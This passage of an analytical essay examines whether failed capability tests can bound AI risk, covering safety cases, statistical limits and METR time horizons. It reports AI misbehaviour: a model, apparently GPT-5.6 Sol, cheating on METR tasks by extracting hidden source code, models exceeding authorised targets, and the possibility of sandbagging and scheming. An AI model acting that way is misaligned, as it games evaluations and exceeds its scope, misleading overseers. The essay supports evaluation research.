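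In each case the developer replaces a user or model it doesn't trust with a bounding adversary. A red team takes the place of the malicious user. To replace the deployed model, the developer builds a model that behaves as the deployed one might in a pessimistic case, for example if it had been sandbagging.

To show how a developer could justify the human substitution, Clymer imagines a red team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber the lone terrorists and are probably more skilled individually. They are not more competent than the whole open-source community, which keeps publishing better scaffolds and fine-tuning methods. But they can read the same publications as the terrorists, so they should remain more capable than the terrorists as these methods improve.

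This makes the problem more manageable, because evaluators no longer have to test every prompt, scaffold and tool, which nobody can do. They only have to show that the group would not find a better set-up than they did, and they can support that by comparing the labour and skill on each side. The comparison is rough, since a hundred contractors with similar training may all overlook a trick that one person working alone finds by chance. Clymer also limits this approach to stationary deployments, in which the model and its environment stay fixed, and he doubts that any developer could produce a bounding adversary for the entire machine-learning research community.

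Evaluators can make the comparison safer by giving themselves advantages that users lack. One is a helpful-only model, which they can test without having to get around refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) treated the scores of a helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3 as an upper-bound proxy for what an adversary could get from the hosted model by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. Another advantage is skill. When they trained a different model on biology, some of the datasets took more expertise to build than a novice would probably have, and they say this helps in estimating the most a novice could gain.

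Human assistance during a run also helps. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) recommends that people step in when an agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the skill being tested, such as a refusal, a CAPTCHA or a broken server. This is impractical across hundreds of tasks but feasible in *open-world evaluations*, which use a small number of long, realistic tasks. The paper describes the purpose as eliciting upper bounds, but a better result achieved with help is an upper bound only if the evaluators can also show that the adversary would do no better.

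### Can evaluations set upper bounds at all?

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations cannot set an upper bound on what a model could do. Evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited a capability optimally, so further training, a new scaffold or a new way of interacting with the model might turn failure into success. One of their examples is that GPT-4 Turbo scored higher when Glazunov and Brand ran it with Naptime. They add that a model that narrowly fails at every component of a dangerous task might look safe but learn the missing skill from material it reads while working. In their view, a failed test alone is not strong evidence that the model lacks the capability, and more thorough testing cannot remove this limitation within the current paradigm.

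In the same paper, Barnett and Thiergart concede that evaluations could in principle assess whether people can misuse an existing model, because evaluators then need to consider only what humans can elicit, not the model's full potential. The evaluators would have to be better than the attackers at finding and exploiting ways to do harm. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outperform amateurs, and that giving them fine-tuning access or a model without safety training would make this easier to justify.

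By conceding this, they in effect accept that an upper bound is possible relative to a specified adversary. Their general argument is about C with no limit on affordances or budget, while the concession is about C with the affordances and budget of, for example, an amateur. Clymer doesn't claim to bound the unrestricted quantity either, because he defines a capability evaluation as bounding risk in a particular deployment. Much of the disagreement goes away once each side specifies whose success it means.

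*Declare and Justify* and Clymer still disagree about the case where the adversary is the model itself. If an autonomous model pursues harmful aims of its own, its use of its capabilities isn't limited by any human's skill. *Declare and Justify* concludes that evaluators would then have to come close to the "true limit" of those capabilities, and that it is currently unclear how anyone could show they had. The proxy premise also becomes harder to defend, since the model might exploit some inhuman route that doesn't require competence at the proxy. Clymer regards the effectiveness of elicitation as a messy empirical question, which leaves more room for a bound.

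A practical objection, which also applies to human adversaries, is that current evaluations overlook important threats or under-elicit the model. Barnett and Thiergart consider this extremely likely. Naptime supports them, because Meta's first score was not an upper bound for any attacker as skilled as Glazunov and Brand. But it also shows how quickly a skilled team can find what a weak test missed. If Meta had given its evaluators the same tools and asked them to stand in for amateurs, its results would have been far better evidence.

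*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) provides a more extreme example of how much depends on the attacker. The researchers put a very small language model, with 1.2 billion weights, into a pipeline for finding software flaws, along with pattern-matching rules, a hand-made collection of exploits and a tool that detects memory errors while a program runs. The pipeline found all 9 flaws they had planted in a test program. Without the hand-made components, the same model found none that caused a verified crash, and it cited the right line of code for only 2. Much of the pipeline's ability therefore came from the software that people had written around the model.

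Building the pipeline took months of work and specialist knowledge, so Riegler and colleagues accept that the expertise required is a real barrier for the median attacker. They consider it largely irrelevant to state-aligned groups and organised criminals, who have the expertise and are the main concern of policy on offensive AI. The barrier also falls once somebody publishes a good scaffold. The researchers refined the pipeline over five versions against the same target in a single case study, so the scores are weak evidence about other software. But the study does show how much more a skilled user can get from a model than an unskilled user with the same weights.

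Riegler and colleagues conclude that a developer should publish its results as lower bounds and disclose how it elicited them. They also acknowledge that the elicitation gap is the best argument for restricting access to a model. If a developer cannot bound what other people will get the model to do, restricting access is a rational precaution.

### Inability arguments in safety cases

Developers argue from failed tests to upper bounds most openly in safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes the standard definition of a safety case as an argument that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". A bound that holds only for named users under stated conditions fits this definition well.

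An argument that a model is too weak to do the harm, called an inability argument, can be direct or indirect, according to *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025). A direct argument relies on tests of the dangerous action itself, while an indirect one relies on tests of a skill that the action is assumed to require, such as long-term planning. The indirect argument has an additional weakness, because the model might be able to perform the action without that skill.

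Goemans and colleagues work through a direct argument about cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They start from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and break it into risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In their main example, a person with technical skills but no security expertise uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer must show that the model cannot raise this person's performance to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

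The proxy tasks are two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. One set tests finding flaws and the other tests exploiting them. To know which scores matter, the developer needs to measure how non-experts and apprentices perform with only an internet search. The evaluators then run the model and argue that they did not under-elicit it. How hard they have to try depends on the attacker. Limited elicitation may be enough for an unsophisticated attacker, but for a sophisticated one the evaluators need to use the best known methods and keep improving the elicitation until the model makes no more spurious failures and further work brings diminishing returns.

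The template also lists defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence. Some concern the elicitation premise. People who discover a better way to elicit a model's capabilities may keep it secret, and a state could fine-tune the model on a private database of software flaws. For both problems, Goemans and colleagues suggest a conservative threshold as a safety margin. They assume some premises without evidence, including that ordinary under-elicitation and sandbagging are the only important ways elicitation can fall short.

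An AI model that fails on the "easiest" risk models, those that need the least sophisticated capabilities, might still cause high concern in others. For example, it might be unable to turn a beginner into an apprentice and still save an expert crew months of work. In their template, Goemans and colleagues recommend evaluating at least the easiest risk models, and reason that a model that fails there is unlikely to cause high concern elsewhere. This inference deserves more suspicion than they give it, because it holds only if the help experts would want is also harder for the model to give. They acknowledge that future work should account for increases in the scale and frequency of attacks as well as gains in skill.

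The template does not use inability to cover unforeseen kinds of attack, because nobody can write a test for them. Instead, it relies on the developer to watch for novel attacks after release and take the model offline if necessary. The developer loses this fallback after publishing the weights, because people can copy and redistribute them.

Google DeepMind has published an indirect inability argument about scheming by Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model schemes when it covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. Google DeepMind argues that a model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances, including how people oversee it) to cause severe harm this way, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. The evidence for the second claim is that the model failed proxy tasks.

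Six outsiders spent three months examining the safety case. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, report that the model's failure on the stealth tests is moderate evidence that it lacks such stealth on the tasks Google DeepMind designed, but only weak evidence that the same holds in deployment. They reach a similar verdict on situational awareness. They could not check the coverage premise because they could not tell whether "the model" included scaffolds, memory and tools, or whether "internal deployment" meant one team or a company of about 185,000 people. They also had no proof that the model had not sandbagged.

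The reviewers question whether severe harm requires stealth at all. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after an erroneous software update sent over four million orders to the market within 45 minutes. That loss required no concealment, so if a model with access to such a system could do comparable damage with one bad change, showing that it is poor at concealment would not show that it is harmless. The reviewers praise Google DeepMind for publishing the case, but they could not tell whether the company had used it to decide on deployment or meant it as research.

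*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a version of this safety case that relies mainly on oversight and other controls. According to the paper, many of the unresolved defeaters would be fatal to an argument based on inability alone. One is that the evidence on stealth and the evidence on situational awareness come from the same method. The original argument requires the model to lack only one of these skills, but a flaw common to the tests could undermine the evidence on both.

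### One customer with a fixed budget

The premises are easiest to satisfy for a weak adversary, as in this invented case. A developer keeps a model on its own servers and sells access to it. The adversary is a customer with $5,000, three months of spare time, some programming skill, no security training and no connection to the target. The customer wants to break into a small water company's network, and the developer sets the danger level at a 10 per cent chance of success.

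Six professional security testers stand in for the customer, using a helpful-only version of the model. They run 60 trials against a replica of such a network, and all 60 fail. Each trial uses $5,000 of access and a week of one tester's time, which the developer judges to be worth more than the customer's three months.

For coverage, the developer can list the tools it offers, and it knows that customers can't fine-tune the model because it doesn't sell that service. The list must also include whatever customers can run on their own computers, such as published scaffolds and open-weight models that might do the steps the hosted model refuses. The testers should use these too. The test covers only the kind of customer it describes, so it may not cover someone who works for the water company and knows a password.

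The elicitation premise looks good because the testers are more skilled than the customer and never lose time to refusals. They should still check that removing the refusals did not damage the model, since a careless job could make the helpful-only version weaker than the product. This damage can be avoided. Wallace and colleagues found that training could bring an open-weight model's refusal rate close to zero while maintaining its scores on general benchmarks.

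The replica has known flaws and nobody watching the alarms, which makes it easier to attack than most real networks. But it also has no employees to deceive. A customer could use the model to write a convincing email to a real accountant, and 60 failures on the replica would be no evidence about whether that would work. To satisfy the proxy premise, the testers would have to include simulated staff or test this kind of deception separately.

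The premise that the model tried its best needs separate evidence, because the model might have recognised that the test was a replica and held back. Mahran argues that behavioural tests alone cannot provide this evidence, so a safety case based only on such tests has to assume that the model cooperated.

If the true success rate were 5 per cent, 60 independent trials would all fail about one time in twenty, since 0.95⁶⁰ is roughly 0.05. After 60 failures, the developer can therefore take u to be about 5 per cent, with the usual 95 per cent confidence. This works only because each trial used the customer's entire budget. If the budget covered twenty such attempts, the customer would need only one to succeed, so his overall chance of success could exceed 5 per cent.

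The developer partly controls stability, since it can repeat the test when a better scaffold appears and can close the customer's account. If all six premises hold, the customer's chance of success is at most about 5 per cent, which is below the danger level. That upper bound is useful for one person but less reassuring if a thousand similar people try, because a 5 per cent success rate would then mean about fifty break-ins. The developer therefore has to consider the likely number of attackers when setting the danger level.

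### A state that holds the weights

Now suppose a state's intelligence agency has stolen the weights. The model and its 60 recorded failures are unchanged. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart cited experts who believed that determined states could steal the weights of leading models, so the first argument's stability premise has to exclude this possibility.

Coverage is the first condition to fail. The agency can connect the model to any tool, fine-tune it and run as many copies as it can pay for. The developer can't list everything the agency could use, because much of the relevant information is classified. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this secrecy makes it hard even to estimate how capable the strongest attackers are.

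The elicitation premise fails too. The agency can remove the refusals itself, so the testers' helpful-only version no longer gives them an advantage. Six testers with a few hundred thousand dollars also can't match the elicitation effort of an organisation with its own specialists, private data and years to work.

The proxy may now be harder than the real task, because the agency can have its own staff do whatever the model is bad at and use the model only for the rest. For example, if the agency already has a spy inside the water company, the model doesn't have to get past the defences that the replica copies. The model could then fail the proxy and still help the agency succeed at the real task.

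The stability premise fails because the developer can't withdraw stolen weights or control what the agency does to them. The other two premises still hold, but only for the testers' set-up, which the agency has no reason to use. The number of trials supports a limit of about 5 per cent on the testers' success rate, and the model may well have done its best for them.

A developer can instead choose a much stronger adversary from the start. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models, Wallace and colleagues specified an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect harmful data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars. They assumed this attacker could not train a comparable model from scratch. Many criminal groups would fall within that description, but a wealthy state might not.

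Barnett and Thiergart give one reason to worry less about states. If a model does not significantly exceed human capabilities, a sophisticated attacker may find it easier to use its own experts than to spend heavily on eliciting the model. This argument concerns how much harm the model would add, so it can hold even when the developer has no upper bound on what the state could make the model do. It weakens if the model makes attacks much cheaper or allows them on a new scale, because the state then has a reason to invest in eliciting the model even if its own experts are more skilled.

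## What do many failed attempts show about the chance of success?

The premise about trials is the easiest of the six to check, because checking it takes only the number of runs and some arithmetic. In the water company example, the model failed all 60 trials, which puts an upper limit u of about 5 per cent on q, its success rate in that one set-up.

### The limit after no successes

If each run succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, then n runs all fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent limit is the value of q at which n straight failures would happen only one time in twenty:

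(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05, so u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After 100 failures in 100 attempts, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the chance of success, u, is 2.95 per cent. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, so after n failures u is close to 3/n unless n is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of how training improves reasoning, uses it to put a limit of about 2.3 per cent on a model's chance of solving a problem it has failed 128 times.

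At a success rate of 2.95 per cent, 100 further attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one success. This follows from the definition of u, since all 100 would fail only one time in twenty. However many failures a tester records, the same number of attempts by somebody else could still be very likely to include a success.

Suppose that users will make 10,000 attempts, and the developer wants the chance of any success to stay below 5 per cent. The success rate u then has to satisfy (1 − u)^10,000 ≥ 0.95, so it can be at most about 0.0005 per cent. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, the developer needs about 584,000 runs without a success, or about 58 runs for every attempt it expects from users.

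| Runs, all failures | 95% limit on the success rate | Chance of a success in 100 more attempts at that rate | Chance in 10,000 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 3% | 95% |
| 100,000 | 0.0030% | 0.3% | 26% |
| 584,000 | 0.0005% | 0.05% | 5% |

A developer could afford 584,000 runs if each is a short answer to a question. The same number of runs would cost about $35 million at $60 each, which is what AISI's most expensive cyber runs cost.

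These are worst-case figures, and the true rate may be well below the limit of 2.95 per cent. If a tester thought beforehand that every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent was equally likely, then after n failures the chance of at least one success in m more attempts would be m/(n + m + 1). After 100 failures, that is about 50 per cent for the next 100 attempts, compared with the worst-case 95 per cent. To get the chance below 5 per cent for 10,000 attempts, this tester would still need about 190,000 failures. Someone with good reasons to expect a very low rate could use fewer failures, but those reasons would then be part of the evidence for the bound.

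Testers of long tasks usually have far fewer runs than this. METR launches six runs per task, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Six failures out of six are compatible with a success rate of 39 per cent. A reported rate of zero therefore means little without the number of runs. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48 per cent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0 per cent. Zero out of fifty cases would be compatible with a rate of 5.8 per cent, and zero out of a thousand with 0.3 per cent.

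### When the attempts are not independent

A run adds evidence only if it could have turned out differently from the ones before it. If a tester sets a model to give its most likely answer every time, 100 runs may be identical. A broken tool or a missing instruction has a similar effect because it handicaps every run. Glazunov and Brand, for example, at first left a sentence out of their prompt, and more attempts with that prompt could not have revealed the omission.

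If a model fails 100 different tasks, with one attempt at each, the 2.95 per cent limit applies to its average success rate on tasks of that kind, provided the tester drew them at random. The model could still solve one task in forty every time, and an attacker may be able to choose one of those tasks. METR found that GPT-5's success rate varied this widely between tasks. On tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

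Running an AI many times on one task gives a good estimate of its success rate on that task but little information about its success rate on similar ones. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AIs on 228 software tasks. METR's original statistical model treats all the runs as independent once it has allowed for how long each task takes people. Nguyen and Fithian call this assumption "certainly wrong", though they add that the resulting estimates may still be right. In their own model, all runs of one AI on one task share a success rate, which varies around the mean μ for tasks of that difficulty. The rate follows a beta distribution with variance ρμ(1 − μ), where ρ is the correlation between runs.

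Even a small correlation raises the limit considerably. With ρ = 0.1, a value that METR (2026) tried in one of its alternative analyses, the 95 per cent limit on μ after 100 failures on one task is 12.7 per cent, compared with 2.95 per cent if there is no correlation. Another 9,900 failures on the same task lower it only to 4.7 per cent, whereas one failure on each of 10,000 unrelated tasks would lower it to 0.03 per cent. A tester who wants to generalise should therefore spend money on more tasks before more repeats.

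The limit also applies only to the tester's set-up, and a small change of set-up can have a large effect on long tasks. Wang and colleagues consider a problem with five steps in which the model gets each step right 30 per cent of the time. If the steps are independent, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24 per cent. They classify a problem as practically impossible for a model that has failed it 128 times, but a model with this success rate has a 73 per cent chance of failing 128 times in a row and a 91 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

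If training raises the success rate per step from 30 to 70 per cent, the rate for the whole problem rises to 17 per cent. Without training, a user who can check each step and repeat it until it is right needs about 17 attempts at single steps on average, compared with about 410 attempts at the whole problem. Testers who score only the final result would miss this, so on long tasks they should also record how often the model completes each step.

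### How success grows with repeated attempts

Researchers measure the effect of retrying with a score called pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If attempts are independent and each has probability p of solving a given task, the chance of solving that task at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The expected pass@k for a set of tasks is the average of these chances.

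Pass@k is the right measure for an attacker who can recognise a success, such as one who can see whether an exploit opens the system. It overstates what someone can do if they can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one. A novice with a hundred different protocols for making a toxin, one of which works, may be little better off than before.

Tasks differ in difficulty, so the average success rate alone is not enough to calculate pass@k, the share of tasks solved within k attempts. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* quotes OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9 per cent of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7 per cent within four. If its chance of success had been 55.9 per cent on every task, four independent attempts would have solved 96 per cent. It evidently solved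 some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, so retrying helped with only a few. With four attempts, GPT-6 Astra went from 88.0 to 99.2 per cent, eliminating almost all of its failures.

The same variation explains why pass@k often follows a smooth curve over a large range of k. On any one task, the chance that every attempt has failed falls exponentially with the number of attempts. Easy tasks are soon solved, but harder ones take more attempts, so the average chance of failure across tasks falls more slowly. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, for example, the expected share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), which is 50 per cent after one attempt, 9 per cent after ten and 1 per cent after a hundred. More generally, if the density of success rates p near zero is proportional to p^(a − 1), the unsolved share eventually falls in proportion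 to k^(−a), a power law that appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

A tester can extrapolate such a line only by assuming something about tasks the model has not yet solved. Suppose that on each attempt a model has a 50 per cent chance of solving a task in one half of the test and a 0.1 per cent chance in the other half. Pass@k is 50.4 per cent with ten attempts and 54.8 per cent with a hundred, which looks like a plateau, but it reaches 82 per cent with a thousand. If the model could never solve the second half, the curve would look almost the same up to a hundred attempts but would stay at 50 per cent after that.

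### Forecasting rare outputs

A tester who records only whether each attempt succeeded loses information about how close the failures came. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use that information to predict outputs too rare to appear in a test. For each prompt, they estimate an *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer shows the behaviour being tested. A language model assigns a probability to every token, so they can calculate the chance of a specific text directly, even if it is one in a billion.

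They then forecast how the highest elicitation probability rises as the number of prompts grows. They transform each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and assume that for high scores the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ falls along a straight line. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. This implies that −log p for the highest-probability prompt shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in prompts. For example, if the highest probability is about 10⁻⁸ among 100 prompts and 10⁻⁶ among 1,000, −log₁₀ p has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. Shrinking it by a quarter at each further step gives a forecast of 10^(−4.5) for 10,000 prompts and about 10^(−3.4), or 1 in 2,400, for 100,000.

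In the main experiment, a helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote prompts designed to get instructions out of a model, 100,000 for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to make forecasts, then compared the forecasts with the results on 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for two Claude models, each before and after safety training.

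The forecast for the most dangerous prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, but some forecasts missed by much more, and the average error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It also underestimated the danger 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the new method. Underestimates are more serious than overestimates because a developer could rely on one when deciding to release a model.

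Most of these tests measured the chance of one exact sentence or keyword, but a model can phrase the same instructions in many ways. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and checking for a keyword anywhere in the answer. In this test, the forecasts were right 75 per cent of the time about when the most dangerous prompt would work more often than not.

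This method is much more informative than counting failed attempts, but it does not set an upper bound on what a determined user could do. The prompts in the test and in the simulated deployment came from the same source, and no attacker adapted prompts to the model's replies. The largest simulated deployments were about a thousand times the size of the test, while real ones receive billions of requests. The method would also be hard to apply to a long cyberattack, because there is no fixed text whose probability a tester could calculate. The tester would have to estimate tiny success rates from repeated runs, and the purpose of a forecast is to avoid paying for those runs.

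### What a confidence interval leaves out

When a model succeeds at some tasks and fails at others, testers usually report an estimate with a 95 per cent confidence interval. METR's *time horizons*, probably the best-known measurements of this kind, show why the top of that interval is not a limit on what the model could do.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically take over tasks that the model completes half the time. METR has skilled people do each task against the clock, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits the curve

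p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p(t) is the model's success rate on tasks that take people a time t, h is the time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR then recalculates h many times on random resamples of the task families, the tasks and the attempts. The spread of the results gives the interval.

METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from 2025, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. The interval accounts for chance in which tasks and runs METR used, but not for a better scaffold, a larger token budget or fine-tuning, because every resample uses runs from the same set-up. A user with a better set-up could get a horizon above 350 minutes even if METR's statistics are correct.

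The interval also leaves out some measurement errors. METR estimates that 80 per cent of individual human attempts come within a factor of about three of a task's true length, but it treats the resulting lengths as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026) added this uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, and the intervals widened by 14 per cent. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the rate at which horizons grow from model to model changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The figures also apply only to METR's kinds of task, mostly software and research. METR (2026) reports that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter.

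A 50 per cent success rate is also an arbitrary standard for danger, because an attacker who can retry might be content with a 5 per cent chance per attempt. On METR's curve, the task length at which a model succeeds with probability p is h(1/p − 1)^(1/β). For a model with a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours and an 80 per cent horizon of 72 minutes, this gives a 5 per cent horizon of about 1,600 hours. This figure is an extrapolation, since METR had no tasks anywhere near that long, but it shows that a 50 per cent horizon can be far below the limit of what an attacker could achieve by retrying.

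### When a model solves nearly the whole test

METR can locate a horizon only if its suite includes tasks that the model fails. If a model solved every task, raising h would always improve the fit, and the best estimate would be infinite. METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January 2026, but only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more, and none takes over 30 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left METR with little evidence for setting an upper limit. METR estimated the model's horizon at 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The top of the interval was 5.5 times the estimate, compared with 2.2 times for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

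When a model's estimated time horizon is close to the length of the longest tasks in the suite, a few tasks can determine the estimate. METR found that leaving out its publicly available tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40 per cent, to about 7 hours, almost entirely because of a handful of machine-learning tasks on which the model did very well. The estimate also depends more on the shape of the fitted curve. When METR counted the model's occasional failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve became steeper and dropped sooner at the long end, where there was little data to constrain it.

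In May 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", and added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The estimate is only a lower bound, and the figure of 16 comes from the range of the test. A model with a horizon of 20 hours and one with a horizon of 200 hours could both have received the same estimate.

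GPT-5.6 Sol caused a further problem, because it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same scaffold. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
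|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not regard any of these as a robust measurement. Its usual method is sensible for tracking progress, since a model shouldn't get credit for stealing the answers. But a run in which the model cheated doesn't show that it would have failed without cheating. Harding and Sharadin's protocol would discard such runs as non-attempts, which here removes all the data on several of the long tasks. An upper bound has to allow for the possibility that every cheating run would have succeeded honestly, and that assumption gives a figure far outside the test's range. METR still judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, but it based this on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the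 long-term trend.

METR has since added much longer tasks. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing a report in The Information, puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a work week, longer than any task in the old suite. The new suite also has more open-ended tasks, and models still fail often at some of them. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

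Adding longer tasks brings the models back within the test's range, but perhaps only briefly. Faisal reports that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, making the longest tasks four times as long gives METR about seven more months before the best models reach the suite's limit again.

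## Does failing a test task show that the model would fail at the real one?

Confidence limits and time horizons describe a model's performance on the tasks in a test. Those tasks usually don't include the one that worries a developer, because nobody can responsibly let a model attack a real power company or help a stranger make a pathogen. Evaluators use a proxy task instead, and must then argue that a model that fails at it would also fail at the real task.

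### Failure at a necessary part

The usual argument is that a model can't do a dangerous task if it can't do one of the steps the task requires. For example, if every way into a company's network requires finding a flaw in its software, a model that can't find flaws can't get in. If an attack has ten required stages and the model can't get through the fourth, the evaluators don't need to test the other nine, some of which may be too dangerous or expensive to try.

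Write D for success at the dangerous task and P for success at the proxy. Under the strict version of the proxy premise, D never happens without P, so Pr(D) can't exceed Pr(P). Now suppose that someone who would fail at the proxy still has a probability r of succeeding at the dangerous task. Then

Pr(D) ≤ Pr(P) + r(1 − Pr(P)).

If Pr(P) is at most 5 per cent and r is 10 per cent, the upper limit on Pr(D) is 14.5 per cent instead of 5. Further failures at the proxy would lower the limit on Pr(P) but would give no information about r. Even if the model could never pass the proxy, Pr(D) could still be 10 per cent.

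The most obvious reason r could be above zero is that there is another route to the same goal. An attacker who has bought an employee's password doesn't need to find a software flaw. Human experts usually list the possible routes, but models learn from different material. Barnett and Thiergart give the example that a language model also trained on genetic data might spot biological threats that people miss.

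A person or a tool can also supply what the model lacks. A language model can't handle laboratory equipment, so it depends on a user who can. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI and biological threats, reports that AI agents did better than the median human expert on laboratory-automation tasks. If machines can handle the equipment, a test that people failed because they handled it clumsily is weaker evidence that the model would fail at the real task.

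The model may also learn the missing part during the task. A model that fails a quiz about the controllers in a water plant might, in a real attack, find the manual on the company's server and learn from it. Barnett and Thiergart think it is hard to predict whether a model that is partly competent at several components of a task would learn the rest this way. Evaluators remove this opportunity when they test each component separately with an empty context. They can restore some of it by supplying manuals and letting the model work through the components in order, but they have to guess which documents a real attacker would find.

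### Tests that are easier or harder than reality

Failing a test task supports an upper bound only if the test is no harder than the real task. The water company replica was easier in one respect, because nobody was watching the alarms, and a hint about where to look would have made it easier still. A model that fails with these advantages would probably fail without them. But short time limits and missing tools make a test harder than the real task, so they may be why the model failed. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, for instance, Claude Mythos Preview was still making progress when it ran out of tokens.

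| | The model fails | The model succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy easier than the real task | Supports an upper bound | Weak evidence about the real task |
| Proxy harder than the real task | Weak evidence about the real task | Supports a lower bound |

Most proxies are easier than reality in some ways and harder in others, and nobody can tell which effect is larger without measuring both.

Biology benchmarks consist mainly of exam questions, which are an easy proxy for real laboratory work. A model that can't answer them is unlikely to guide a beginner through that work. In a post for METR (2026), Luca Righetti explains that companies could until recently use scores below those of human experts to help rule out risks. Then OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. This removed the evidence for an upper bound, but it didn't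 show that a beginner with o3 could do anything new in a laboratory, which had to be tested with beginners in a laboratory.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, with Righetti as a senior author) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They spent eight weeks of summer 2025 on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group of 77 could use language models as well as the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet. The models were the best then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

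The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with models (5.2 per cent) and five without (6.6 per cent) did so. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so models might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

Far fewer participants finished than Hong and colleagues had expected. They planned the trial assuming that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the model group would finish, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed predicted 12 and 27 per cent. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

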